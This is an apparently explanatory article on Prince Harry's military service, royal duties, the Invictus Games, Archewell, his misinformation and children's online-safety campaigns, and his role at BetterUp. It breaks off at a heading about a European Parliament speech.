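# Prince Harry's career and his advocacy on technology and AI

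## Army service, royal duties and the Invictus Games

Prince Harry, Duke of Sussex (born 1984), is the younger son of King Charles III and fifth in line to the British throne. He was an army officer for ten years and carried out official royal duties until 2020. He has since campaigned on misinformation, children's online safety and artificial intelligence. In AI policy, he is best known for signing the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform all humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and the public supports its development.

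### The army, 2005–2015

Harry left Eton College in 2003 and spent part of a gap year working with orphaned children in Lesotho. In May 2005 he entered the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, where the British Army trains its officers. In April 2006 he became a cornet (the equivalent of a second lieutenant) in the Blues and Royals, a cavalry regiment, and by the end of that year he commanded a troop of 11 soldiers and four Scimitar reconnaissance vehicles.

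Harry's regiment was due to go to Iraq in 2007, and people argued publicly about whether he should go with it. He had said that he would leave the army if his superiors kept him safe at home while his men went to war. General Sir Richard Dannatt, the head of the army, announced on 30 April that he had personally decided to send Harry, then reversed the decision on 16 May. Harry had already attracted several threats, and an attempt to kill or capture him would also have endangered the soldiers around him. He said he would abide by the decision and stayed in the army.

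Harry got to a war zone by another route, as a forward air controller, the soldier on the ground who directs aircraft to their targets. He trained in the summer of 2007 and spent ten weeks that winter doing the job in Helmand Province in southern Afghanistan. The posting was secret and depended on a news blackout. The army pulled him out at once when the German newspaper *Bild* and the Australian magazine *New Idea* broke the blackout in early 2008. He was the first member of the royal family to serve in a war zone since his uncle Prince Andrew flew helicopters in the Falklands War.

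Harry then retrained as a pilot. He failed his first attempt at the theory test in February 2009, but earned his wings by May 2010 and qualified on the Apache attack helicopter the following year. In September 2012 he returned to Helmand, this time publicly, for twenty weeks as an Apache co-pilot and gunner. Within days of his arrival, the press reported a Taliban threat against his life, and an attack on his base, Camp Bastion, killed two US marines.

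In his 2023 memoir, *Spare*, he wrote that he had killed 25 Taliban fighters over six missions on this tour. He said his training had taught him to think of them as chess pieces and not as people, and that the number gave him neither satisfaction nor shame. British politicians and military figures criticised the passage, as did members of the Taliban.

In 2014 Harry took a desk job in London, where he helped coordinate army projects and commemorations. He then spent a month on secondment to the Australian forces. He resigned his commission in June 2015. In 2021 he called his army years "the happiest times in my life".

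### Royal duties and Heads Together

For most of this period Harry was also a working royal, carrying out official duties on behalf of the monarch. These duties are counted as engagements, such as a visit, a reception, a ceremony or a day of a foreign tour. He completed 1,190 engagements between 2006 and 2019, or about 85 a year, a fair number given that he had a full-time army job until 2015.

Harry's royal duties included diplomacy and support for causes. In 2012 he toured Belize, the Bahamas and Jamaica for Queen Elizabeth II's Diamond Jubilee, while Jamaica's prime minister was considering making the country a republic. On a 2013 tour of the United States, he promoted British interests, the rehabilitation of injured troops and his own charities. In July 2016 he took an HIV test live on the royal family's Facebook page to show how simple it was and encourage others to get tested.

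Harry's best-known domestic cause was mental health. In 2016 he, his brother William and his sister-in-law Catherine founded Heads Together, a campaign to raise awareness of it. Harry spoke about the subject more personally than was usual in his family. On a podcast in 2017 he said that he had sought counselling years after the death of his mother, Diana, Princess of Wales, and had been "very close to a complete breakdown on numerous occasions". The campaign led to two practical services. In May 2019 William, Catherine, Harry and Harry's wife, the American actress Meghan Markle, launched Shout, the UK's first 24-hour text messaging service for people in distress. HeadFIT, a mental fitness platform for the armed forces, followed in April 2020, with the Ministry of Defence and King's College London as partners.

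It is hard to say how much any of this changed behaviour. In 2021 UCAS, the British university admissions service, reported that more applicants were declaring mental health problems, and named Harry's remarks about his panic attacks and anxiety as one contributing factor. This is suggestive evidence at best, since much else was changing for young people during the pandemic.

### The Invictus Games

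In 2013 Harry visited the Warrior Games in Colorado, an annual competition that the US Department of Defense runs for wounded, injured and ill service personnel and veterans. He saw a British team compete and decided to start an international version, which took ten months to organise. A veterans' fund within the royal brothers' foundation provided £500,000, and the Treasury provided the same amount from fines on banks for rigging the Libor interest rate. The first Invictus Games ran in London from 10 to 14 September 2014, with around 300 competitors from 13 countries.

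The event has grown fairly steadily since. Eighteen nations took part in Sydney in 2018 and 21 in Düsseldorf in 2023. The latest Games, in Vancouver and Whistler in February 2025, drew more than 500 competitors from 23 nations and were the first to include winter sports. Birmingham will host the next Games from 10 to 17 July 2027, with 26 nations expected, and Daejeon, South Korea, will host in 2029. Harry remains patron of the Invictus Games Foundation, which owns the event and chooses the host cities.

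The most detailed published study of whether the Games help competitors found mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Examination of Military Veterans' Invictus Games Stress Experiences*, Roberts, Arnold and colleagues (2019) followed 40 members of the UK team for the 2016 Games in Orlando, along with 20 veterans who played competitive sport but did not go. Both groups filled in questionnaires at seven points, from six weeks before the Games to six weeks after, and gave saliva samples at four points so the researchers could measure cortisol, a stress hormone.

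Veterans' anger and dejection rose as the Games approached, while their excitement and happiness fell. Pressures from teammates and team culture also increased. Veterans who reported more organisational stress (over selection, coaching or logistics, for example) tended to report worse mental health and to rate their own performance lower. More intense organisational stress was also associated with higher cortisol exposure at the competition. Veterans who saw the pressure as a challenge, or who tackled problems directly, reported better well-being.

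These are associations in a small sample. The comparison group is imperfect because it consisted of veterans the team had not selected, and being passed over may itself affect mood. The six-week follow-up is also too short to show whether competitors end up better off.

The Invictus Games Foundation's *Beyond The Finish Line* (2024) announced an evaluation that compared people who competed in Sydney in 2018 with people who did not. Competitors' well-being improved more. Cobseo, the confederation of British service charities, described the same research in *Invictus Games participants saw positive benefits from competitive sports*. It reported that people who trained but did not compete also benefited, though competitors had the largest health improvements. The researchers suggested a "Games Effect".

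I̶t seems likely that some of that effect is selection.

 

Teams hold trials, so the people who reach the Games may already be in better shape, or recovering faster, than those who do not. The researchers also found that mental fitness and resilience training tended to do more good than sports development, and stressed that activities between Games were important. Much of the benefit may therefore not require an international event.

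Interview studies describe what competitors get out of the Games, but they cannot measure an effect. *Military veteran athletes' experiences of competing at the 2016 Invictus Games* is based on interviews with 15 competitors and reports that their reasons for joining and staying were often specific to veterans. In *Understanding the role of invictus games in supporting the transition*, Mackintosh, Reavill and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight physically disabled veterans about sport and leaving the forces, and analysed their accounts for narratives ranging from "struggling against decline" to "dramatic overcoming". The researchers recruited all eight through the Foundation's own page, so the sample probably over-represents people who think well of it.

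The Foundation has also faced criticism over money and care. In 2024 it cut its direct grants to veterans' groups by 63 percent, from £534,973 to £200,328, while its income rose by 41 percent. The cut seems at odds with the research on between-Games support. Scott Snow, a Canadian veteran who was seriously injured playing wheelchair rugby in Düsseldorf, sued Canada's defence department and armed forces in 2025 for $2.4 million, alleging that veteran competitors had no sports-injury insurance. The Canadian government acknowledged the gap and introduced cover for future Games, but not retroactively. Snow said that neither the Invictus leadership nor Harry's office had replied when he tried to contact them.

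### The terms of the 2020 departure

In January 2020 Harry and Meghan announced that they would step back as senior members of the royal family and divide their time between Britain and North America. They had hoped to keep some connection to the role, but under the settlement that Buckingham Palace published on 18 January, they would carry out no more official duties and would no longer represent the Queen. They kept the style "His/Her Royal Highness" (HRH) but agreed not to use it. They would also become financially independent. Until then, 95 percent of their income had come from the £2.3 million a year that Harry's father gave them out of his estate, the Duchy of Cornwall.

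The arrangement took effect on 31 March 2020, with a review after twelve months. In February 2021 the Palace confirmed that Harry would give up his honorary military appointments, including Captain General of the Royal Marines, which he had taken over from his grandfather Prince Philip in 2017. He also lost the presidency of the Queen's Commonwealth Trust and his rugby patronages. He kept his private patronages, including Invictus.

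The couple also lost their automatic police protection in Britain when they left. Harry challenged the decision in court, and the Court of Appeal ruled against him in May 2025. By then he was earning his living in California through media contracts, a job at the coaching company BetterUp and other ventures connected to Archewell, the organisation he and Meghan set up in 2020. He was also still pursuing a privacy case against the publisher of the *Daily Mail*.

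### The Sentebale dispute

The charities Harry kept after 2020 included Sentebale, which he had founded in 2006 with Prince Seeiso of Lesotho to help children whose parents had died of AIDS. It now supports young people in Lesotho and Botswana. In March 2025 both founders resigned as patrons, and the trustees left too, after falling out with the chair, Sophie Chandauka. Harry said the relationship between the board and its chair was beyond repair, the Associated Press (2025) reported, while Chandauka accused him of orchestrating a campaign of bullying and harassment to force her out.

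The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, published its conclusions in August 2025 in *Regulator concludes case into Sentebale*. It traced the dispute to a new fundraising strategy that the trustees had tried to introduce in the United States in 2023, amid financial strain after the pandemic. It found no evidence of "widespread or systemic" bullying or harassment, or of "over-reach" by Chandauka or Harry. It did find mismanagement in the muddled delegation of powers to the chair and the lack of a proper process for internal complaints. It also criticised all parties for letting the dispute play out in public.

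Both sides found some support in the Commission's report. Prince Harry's spokesperson said it made no finding of wrongdoing against him but fell "troublingly short" because the children would bear the consequences of the chair's actions, according to The Nightly. Sentebale said the Commission's action plan matched what its board was already doing, The Independent reported, and Chandauka praised the founders' vision.

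However, the findings do not fully vindicate either side. The Commission does not rule on internal disputes, and it acknowledged that several of those involved strongly felt they had been treated badly. Patrons do not have trustees' legal duties, so the mismanagement finding could not have applied to Harry.

In March 2026 Sentebale sued Harry and a former trustee, Mark Dyer, for libel, calling them the "architects" of an adverse media campaign, according to Daily Sabah's *Charity co-founded by Prince Harry sues him for libel in London court* (2026). Both men rejected the claim, and by October Sentebale had paused it amid worries that legal costs could threaten the charity's survival.

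### The return to Britain, August 2026

In August 2026 Harry, Meghan and their two children moved to Britain. *Prince Harry and Meghan are returning to the UK with their children* (Kirka and Pollard, 2026) described the move as an extended stay. The children enrolled at British schools, and the family took a private house outside London while keeping their homes in California and Portugal. The couple did not resume royal duties, but a source close to them said Harry would be able to spend more time on his British charities.

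On 7 September the Lord Chamberlain, the most senior official in the royal household, wrote on the King's behalf to senior figures in government and the military about Prince Harry and Meghan. He confirmed that the couple remained non-working royals, would continue not to use their royal titles and would do any charity work in a private capacity. ABC News' *King Charles III clarifies status of Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan* (2026) linked the letter to a worry among some palace observers that the couple might become a sort of parallel court. The couple's representatives received a copy only 72 minutes before its release to the press, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in Kirka's *Harry and Meghan surprised by the way Buckingham Palace released letter* (2026).

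Foreign governments sometimes treat Harry's projects as the Crown's. Uganda had agreed in July to join the Invictus Games, but after the letter its military chief, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, said the country would not take part in anything without the King's approval. Uganda rejoined later in September, after the King's private secretary assured Kainerugaba by telephone that the Games had that approval.

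## Archewell, BetterUp and the campaign against misinformation

Harry traces his concern about misinformation to the press. He blames newspapers for the death of his mother in 1997, when paparazzi were pursuing her car through Paris, and for attacks on Meghan that he says drove the couple out of royal life. In November 2016, a few months after he and Meghan met, his communications secretary, Jason Knauf, issued an unusually blunt statement condemning a "wave of abuse and harassment" against her. Knauf cited a front-page smear, the racial undertones of comment pieces, and open sexism and racism from social media trolls, and said Harry was worried about her safety.

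Harry has since treated tabloids and trolls as parts of the same problem. In October 2021 Bot Sentinel, a company that tracks abuse on Twitter, attributed about 70 percent of the hateful tweets it had collected about the couple to 83 accounts. Its founder, Christopher Bouzy, later appeared in the couple's Netflix documentary, so he is hardly neutral. But the finding is plausible, since a small share of users write most of the posts on many social networks.

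Harry has sued three newspaper groups over phone hacking and other unlawful ways of getting information. He won against the publisher of the *Daily Mirror* in 2023, when the High Court found "widespread and habitual" hacking. In 2025 Rupert Murdoch's *The Sun* apologised for years of intrusion and agreed to pay substantial damages, according to Pylas's *Prince Harry and 6 others must pay initial $13 million* (2026). In the third case, against the *Daily Mail*'s publisher, Associated Newspapers, Mr Justice Nicklin dismissed every claim by Harry and six others, including Elton John, on 7 July 2026. He considered 57 articles and would not infer unlawful methods where a lawful source was a realistic possibility, according to Inforrm's *Lawrence and others v Associated Newspapers* (2026). Harry called the ruling a "complete and obvious whitewash", Dawn's *Britain's Prince Harry loses legal battle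 over 'invasion of privacy' by tabloid* (2026) reported. In August the judge called the claimants' conduct "unreasonable to a high degree" and ordered them to pay an initial £9.5 million in costs, with perhaps £25 million more to follow. Harry and five of the others have applied for permission to appeal, according to Reuters' *Prince Harry seeks to appeal Daily Mail lawsuit, lawyer says* (2026).

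### Archewell

Harry and Meghan founded Archewell in 2020, after giving up royal duties. Its commercial side makes films and podcasts. Archewell Productions signed a five-year deal with Netflix in September 2020 and replaced it in August 2025 with a first-look deal, which gives Netflix the first chance to buy the couple's projects. Spotify ended its contract with Archewell Audio in June 2023 after a single 12-episode series, *Archetypes*.

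In January 2022, musicians including Neil Young pulled their songs from Spotify, a business partner of Harry and Meghan, over false claims about COVID-19 on Joe Rogan's podcast. The couple said they had been raising concerns about misinformation with the company since April 2021, but they kept their contract. Spotify responded to the wider row by adding health information links to podcast episodes about the virus.

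The charitable side, the Archewell Foundation, began with about $13 million in 2021. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money on behalf of other donors, gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave the other $3 million. The public gave less than $4,500. The foundation granted $1.2 million in 2022 and $1.3 million in 2023, when it had $11.2 million available according to its own unaudited figures. California's attorney general barred it from fundraising in May 2024 over late paperwork, but lifted the ban within the month.

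Archewell's technology grants went mainly to research centres, journalists and campaigners. It backed the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against addictive and manipulative design, UCLA's Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, and Harvard's Institute for Rebooting Social Media. In 2022 it created a $100,000 digital civil rights award with the NAACP, and in 2023 it gave $90,000 to The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies. It also helped found a $2 million fund for youth groups working on technology, and in August 2024 it launched the Parents' Network for families harmed by social media. These sums are modest for the field, and Archewell probably helped mainly by drawing attention to the work.

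In December 2025 the foundation became Archewell Philanthropies and moved to fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives a project's donations and handles its legal and financial administration. Archewell laid off staff, and its executive director, James Holt, took an advisory role. Fiscal sponsorship probably makes Archewell's finances harder to follow, because sponsored projects do not usually file their own tax returns.

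### Stop Hate for Profit

Harry's first large technology campaign targeted Facebook's advertising revenue. In June 2020 a group of US organisations including the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and the racial justice group Color of Change launched Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. Facebook earned almost all its revenue from advertising, so the organisers thought advertisers could exert pressure that ordinary users could not. They wanted Facebook to appoint a senior executive with civil rights expertise, submit to independent audits of hate and misinformation, and refund companies whose advertisements had run beside content it later removed.

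Harry and Meghan called company heads and marketing chiefs to win support. Harry described the calls in an August 2020 essay for the business magazine *Fast Company* and argued that advertisers were helping to fund "a crisis of hate, a crisis of health, and a crisis of truth".

More than 1,000 companies joined the boycott, but it had little effect on Facebook's revenue, which was $21.5 billion in the quarter that included July, 22 percent higher than a year earlier, because millions of small advertisers kept advertising. Facebook did meet some of the organisers' demands, banning Holocaust denial in October 2020 and hiring a vice-president for civil rights the following January. These changes are hard to credit to the boycott alone, since auditors Facebook had commissioned were pressing for stronger civil rights leadership at the same time. Nobody has shown how many companies joined because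 the couple called.

### The Aspen commission

The Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, set up its Commission on Information Disorder in January 2021. *What can we do about society's 'information disorder'?* (Ingram, 2021) reports that Craig Newmark, founder of the classified advertising site Craigslist, funded the commission. Harry joined in March, calling misinformation a "humanitarian issue".

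The co-chairs were the journalist Katie Couric, the former US cybersecurity chief Chris Krebs and Rashad Robinson, the president of Color of Change. Stelter counted sixteen commissioners in *Information disorder 'creates a chain reaction of harm'*. Most had far more relevant experience than Harry. They included Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had founded the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington. Another commissioner, Yasmin Green, worked for Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which was one of the companies under discussion.

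Several commissioners also had links to Archewell. Archewell supported Robinson's organisation and UCLA's internet centre, which Safiya Noble, a commissioner, co-founded. Noble also won the first NAACP-Archewell award. In 2022 Archewell funded Cortico, a non-profit led by another commissioner, Deb Roy. These links were not improper, but they mean that the commission and Archewell's grantees were not wholly independent in supporting Harry's views.

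The commission worked for about six months and consulted outside experts. Partway through, the co-chairs set out their priorities in Aspen Digital's *Commission on Information Disorder Interim Report* (2021) and invited the public to contribute ideas. The final report came out on 15 November 2021.

"Information disorder" covers misinformation (false information spread without intent to deceive), disinformation (falsehoods spread in order to deceive) and malinformation (true information used to cause harm, such as a leaked private address). The Aspen Institute's *Commission on Information Disorder Final Report* (2021) calls misinformation and disinformation a "force multiplier" for society's other problems, including disease, climate change and racism. It also argues that removing posts would not be enough, because falsehoods find an audience through existing inequality and distrust.

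The commissioners' more alarming premise was that bad information had become as prevalent, persuasive and persistent as good information. The evidence that it had become as prevalent is weak. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up only 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet. Their estimate counted material from known fake-news sites, so it missed false claims by politicians or in mainstream outlets, and it predated the pandemic. Still, 0.15 percent is very far from parity. A better argument for the commission's concern is that rare falsehoods can do serious damage, for instance by persuading someone to refuse a vaccine.

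The commissioners made 15 recommendations, in three groups.

| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Increase transparency | Protect public-interest research; disclose high-reach content; disclose content moderation decisions; disclose advertising data |
| Build trust | Expose how disinformation exploits inequality; build healthier online spaces; diversify the technology and media workforce; invest in local news; strengthen norms of accountability; secure election information |
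| Reduce harms | Create a coordinated federal strategy; set up a public restoration fund; invest in civic education and digital literacy; hold "superspreaders" to account; amend Section 230 |

The proposal on high-reach content would require platforms to regularly publish the posts they show to large audiences, along with the accounts behind them and the number of people reached. Outsiders often cannot see which falsehoods are spreading, so they cannot check a platform's claims about how well it is handling them. This seems to be one of the commission's best ideas, because it would give researchers evidence without requiring anyone to remove content.

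"Superspreaders" are accounts that spread falsehoods to very large audiences. The commissioners wanted platforms to act against them faster, with penalties in proportion to their impact, and to make no exceptions for politicians. How much this would achieve depends on how much of the misinformation comes from a few accounts. In March 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, attributed 65 percent of the anti-vaccine posts in its sample to twelve people. Facebook replied that the twelve accounted for about 0.05 percent of views of vaccine-related content on its service. Both figures could be roughly right, because the first is a share of anti-vaccine posts and the second is a share of views of everything about vaccines, including official advice.

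Section 230 is the part of a 1996 US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The commissioners proposed removing this protection for paid advertisements and promoted posts, and for platforms' own product design, including the algorithms that recommend content. If someone paid to promote a false accusation against a surgeon, for example, the surgeon could sue the platform as well as the advertiser.

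However, this would have a limited effect on misinformation, because Section 230 matters only when someone has grounds to sue, and most false statements break no law. A post claiming that vaccines cause infertility, for example, defames nobody in particular, so the platform would usually face little legal risk even without immunity.

Few of the recommendations became US policy. Members of Congress introduced bills to narrow Section 230 and to give researchers access to platform data, but none had become law by the end of 2024. In August 2024, however, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's own recommendations in a case over a child's death. In an attempt at a federal strategy, the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022, but scrapped it that August after critics compared it to a ministry of truth.

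The platforms mostly moved away from what the commission wanted. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought it. In August 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to see which posts were spreading, and in January 2025 it announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. Researchers fared better in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data. But European lawmakers had proposed that law almost a year before the commission reported.

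Local news is the one area where Harry could help carry out a recommendation himself. In 2023 Archewell joined Press Forward, an initiative led by the MacArthur Foundation to fund local reporting.

### The Twitter warning and the free-speech objection

Six days before the commission reported, Harry told a *Wired* magazine conference that he had tried to warn Twitter about the attack on the US Capitol. He said he and Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, had been emailing each other, and that on 5 January 2021 he had told Dorsey the platform "was allowing a coup to be staged". The attack came the next day, and Harry said he had not heard from Dorsey since.

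The story rests on Harry's word, since he did not publish the emails and Twitter declined to comment. It is believable, because people were openly discussing violence online by then and others gave similar warnings. Anika Collier Navaroli, who worked on Twitter's content policies, told the congressional committee investigating the attack that she had spent months urging the company to act. Her testimony is better evidence of what Twitter knew. If Harry's account is accurate, it mainly shows that he could contact a chief executive directly but had no visible effect.

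By then, Harry's campaign had run into an objection about free speech. In May 2021, on Dax Shepard's podcast *Armchair Expert*, he called the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, "bonkers". He was talking about media intrusion, and said he did not really understand the amendment because he had been in the country only a short time. American conservatives criticized the remark. Senator Ted Cruz said it was nice that Harry could say it, and Congressman Dan Crenshaw joked about doubling the size of his Independence Day party. In Britain, Nigel Farage said Harry had "lost the plot".

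The serious argument behind the mockery is that whoever decides what counts as misinformation will sometimes get it wrong. From February 2021 Facebook removed claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule on 26 May, 13 days after Harry's podcast appearance, as scientists and the US government took the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. American courts are wary of giving the state this power. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because it saw no general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. Weakening Section 230 could also lead platforms to delete lawful posts to protect themselves from lawsuits.

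In *Harper's* in 2021, the journalist Joseph Bernstein placed the commission in an industry he called "Big Disinfo". He argued that people in this industry exaggerated how easily online content changes minds, and that this flattered the platforms, whose business depends on convincing advertisers of the same thing.

The commissioners had at least a partial answer to this objection. They acknowledged hard trade-offs between free speech and limiting misinformation, and aimed to reduce the worst harms instead of eliminating falsehood. One of them, Jameel Jaffer, runs Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which goes to court to defend free speech. Their transparency proposals also would not change who makes decisions about individual posts. The objection is much stronger against the superspreader proposal, which asks companies to punish people quickly for speech that is usually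 legal.

Associated Newspapers made a similar complaint about Harry's lawsuits, calling the case against it part of a campaign "to muzzle the free press". The charge is unconvincing as a general one, because the *Mirror* case concerned phone hacking, which is a crime, and free speech does not require anyone to tolerate it. The claimants' heavy defeat in 2026 does give Associated better grounds for complaining about its own case.

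### BetterUp

Harry took a job at BetterUp in the same week that he joined the Aspen commission. The company, founded in 2013, sells coaching to businesses for their employees, mostly by video, and promotes what it calls mental fitness. He had used one of its coaches. Abril's *Prince Harry gets a new title* (2021) reported that, as BetterUp's first chief impact officer, he would help with product strategy and charitable contributions and speak publicly about mental health. IBTimes UK's *Prince Harry lands Silicon Valley job as executive officer for startup* reported that he would not manage a team but would attend company events.

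BetterUp did not disclose Harry's pay. Its chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, said he had hired Harry for his advocacy and that the publicity was merely a perk (Chea and Dalton, 2021, *Hiring Prince Harry was no publicity stunt, tech startup CEO says*). That publicity was valuable to a company that was raising money. BetterUp's valuation rose from $1.7 billion in early 2021 to $4.7 billion that October, but mental health start-ups were booming, so it is impossible to work out how much Harry contributed.

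In 2022 BetterUp changed how it paid its more than 2,000 coaches, who worked as contractors. The Daily Beast's *A Revolt Is Brewing at Prince Harry's Silicon Valley Gig BetterUp* described weeks of turmoil. City AM's *Prince Harry's role at $5bn life coaching firm* reported that the new system would judge coaches partly on how "life changing" clients found their advice, and that some called it a "sneaky pay cut". Coaches also asked what Harry actually did, and one complained about the number of high-profile executives the company had hired. BetterUp soon began to retreat from the changes. The Daily Beast's *Prince Harry's Silicon Valley Gig Chops 16% of Staff Amid Tumult* reported that the company laid off more than 100 people, 16 percent of its staff, in 2023.

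None of these reports shows that Harry had any part in setting coaches' pay. The dispute was still awkward for him, because his job was to represent the company's concern for people's well-being and its own coaches felt badly treated.

BetterUp has also sold an AI coach since 21 January 2025 (BetterUp, 2025). Employees can use it to rehearse a difficult conversation or work through a problem, and it can refer them to a human coach. Later that year the company combined its AI and human coaching more closely, so that the AI handles everyday practice and human coaches take on harder problems. It also linked the AI to the workplace messaging services Slack and Teams and let employers build their own policies into its advice, according to BetterUp's *Go from coaching the few to scaling change for all* (2025).

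BetterUp reported 95 percent satisfaction among early customers and a 16 percent rise in confidence after AI coaching. These figures are weak evidence that the product works, because BetterUp sells it and gave no comparison with people who had no coaching or only a human coach. In BetterUp's own survey, only 15 percent of employees preferred an AI coach, while 34 percent preferred a human and 51 percent were interested in both.

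On 6 November 2026 Robichaux announced that Harry would become a senior adviser. He will work on projects with some of BetterUp's largest corporate customers and have more time for investments, new businesses and charity, according to a *People* report quoted in Celebitchy's *Prince Harry is transitioning from Chief Impact Officer to senior advisor* (2026). He still works with the company, although some headlines called the change an exit. He had been one of its executives for the first 21 months that its AI coach was on sale, and he began campaigning on AI during that time. His original duties included product strategy, but neither he nor BetterUp has said publicly whether he helped shape the AI coach.

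## Children's safety on social media

By 2022 Harry was talking less about false posts and more about how social media companies design their services. That year he spoke by video link at the launch of a child safety toolkit from the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online. He criticised social media companies for making "unimaginable money" from people's attention and information, the Jersey Evening Post reported. Focusing on design avoids part of the free-speech objection to his earlier campaign, because banning a feature such as autoplay doesn't require anyone to decide which posts are true.

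Archewell also began interviewing families, and the Archewell Foundation (2023) published a report on these sessions with parents and young people. Almost all the young people said they had joined a platform before turning 13, the usual minimum age. Archewell did not choose participants at random, so the sessions are better evidence of what worries families than of how common the problems are.

### The Parents' Network

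In August 2024 Archewell opened the Parents' Network to parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. It had first run a two-year pilot, according to LBBOnline's *The Archewell Foundation Initiative Helps Parents Keep Children Safe Online* (2024). The network is a free, private support group for parents whose children died or suffered because of online harms, including bullying, sexual exploitation and eating disorders. The Archewell Foundation tells some of their stories on the network's website. One couple's daughter took her own life after being bullied in secret, and another parent's daughter overdosed after dealers pursued her online.

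Members can join peer groups and learning sessions, and the network trains those who want to take their experiences to legislators. The Archewell Foundation's *Supporting Parents* describes the network as both a place to heal and a catalyst for change. Combining the two risks making newly bereaved parents feel they ought to campaign before they are ready.

The Clinton Foundation's *No Child Lost to Social Media* valued the programme at $6 million over two years and listed three partners: the campaign group Accountable Tech, the Center for Applied Research Solutions and The Dinner Party Labs. That is much more than Archewell gave in grants in 2023, but the figure estimates total value, so it may include donated work as well as cash. 5Rights is also a partner, and in October 2025 the network joined forces with the American group ParentsTogether, The Independent reported. There seems to be no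 published evaluation of how much the network helps its members.

### The "human experiment" speech

On 24 September 2024 Harry spoke for 11 minutes at the Clinton Global Initiative, an annual meeting in New York of politicians, donors and business leaders. He took out his phone and told the audience that his lock screen was a picture of his children. Lock-screen photographs of other people's children then appeared behind him. He said these children had all died "because of social media". *Harry warns 'our kids can't wait' in call for change* (Elston, 2024) also quotes his main charge against the platforms: "We were promised a human experience. Instead, we've been a human experiment."

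Harry asked why society held executives to "the lowest ethical standards" and wanted them to fix their products instead of giving parents more tips. The Parents' Network itself offers tips on Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, but presents them as a stopgap until the companies change their designs. Harry also called on shareholders to demand change, which was probably the weakest of his requests because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

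"All because of social media" is also a stronger claim than an inquest would usually support. In 2022 a London coroner examined the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. He concluded that the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", a serious finding against the platforms, but he also cited her depression.

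Archewell turned the photographs into the Lost Screen Memorial, which stood in New York for 24 hours in April 2025. Its 50 large, smartphone-shaped light boxes each showed a child's lock-screen picture. At the opening, Harry criticised companies for citing a dead child's privacy when they refuse to show parents what the child was doing online, according to LBC's *Harry and Meghan call for stronger social media protection for children*. Britain partly addresses this problem through the Online Safety Act 2023, which allows a coroner to ask the regulator, Ofcom, to get this information from a platform.

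### Families in court

In February 2026 Harry and Meghan met bereaved British families in Los Angeles, where a young woman's case against Meta and Google's YouTube had just gone to trial. She said the two companies had hooked her as a child. "None of you should be here," Harry told the families, according to The Independent's *Prince Harry tells families battling social media giants in court* (2026). The couple's office said in a statement that Archewell had "stood with and supported" parents and campaigners around the case (Reddin, *Harry and Meghan's office issues official statement*, 2026).

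On 25 March the jury found both companies liable and awarded her $6 million. Coast FM's *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark social media trial* (2026) reported that Harry and Meghan said "accountability has finally arrived". Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app, and Google said YouTube was a streaming platform, not social media, according to TheWrap.

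Her lawyers challenged the design of the products instead of the posts on them, which helped them get past Section 230's protection for websites. Matthew Herrick had made a similar argument when he sued the dating app Grindr in 2017, after his former boyfriend used fake profiles to harass him. The courts threw out his case under Section 230 (Bond, 2026, *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era*).

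On 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a much larger sum, $375 million in civil penalties. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by nearly every US state. The following month, Harry called bans, settlements and payouts "incomplete remedies", according to AP's *Prince Harry warns AI chatbots can be more dangerous than social media* (2026).

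These cases have given companies a strong financial reason to change but are limited evidence about harm to children in general. The Los Angeles jury decided only that the companies were responsible for harm to one person, and a company may settle because a trial is expensive and unpredictable.

### Privacy and the IAPP keynote

Six days after the Los Angeles verdict, Harry gave a keynote in Washington to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose members work on data protection and, increasingly, AI governance. He said his connection to privacy, "and the lack of it", began at birth. He described his lawsuits against newspapers, then argued that breaches of privacy had "morphed into commercial tactics across industries", especially technology. According to Paul's *Harry reveals 'personal' cost of legal fight*, he had come to see his own case as a small example of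 an "extraction problem", in which other people take and profit from personal information.

He argued for regulation on this basis. "Regulation is part of innovation, but it's uncomfortable," he said in the interview after his speech (Ross, 2026, *Prince Harry Says He's "Kept Awake At Night" Over "Privacy Issue"*). MLex reported that he wanted companies to build privacy and safety into their systems from the start, and that he said AI gave them a "rare opportunity" to do so.

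Harry's comparison of social media platforms to newspapers explains his motives better than it supports a particular law. He accused newspapers of getting information secretly and illegally. Platforms mostly collect it openly, under terms their users have accepted, although a 12-year-old's acceptance means very little. Courts can punish hacking after it happens, but limiting routine data collection requires rules that apply in advance. Two of his other positions are also hard to reconcile with his concern for privacy. He wants parents to be able to see the data of a child who has died, and he supports a European law that would make many more people prove their age.

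### The European Parliament speech

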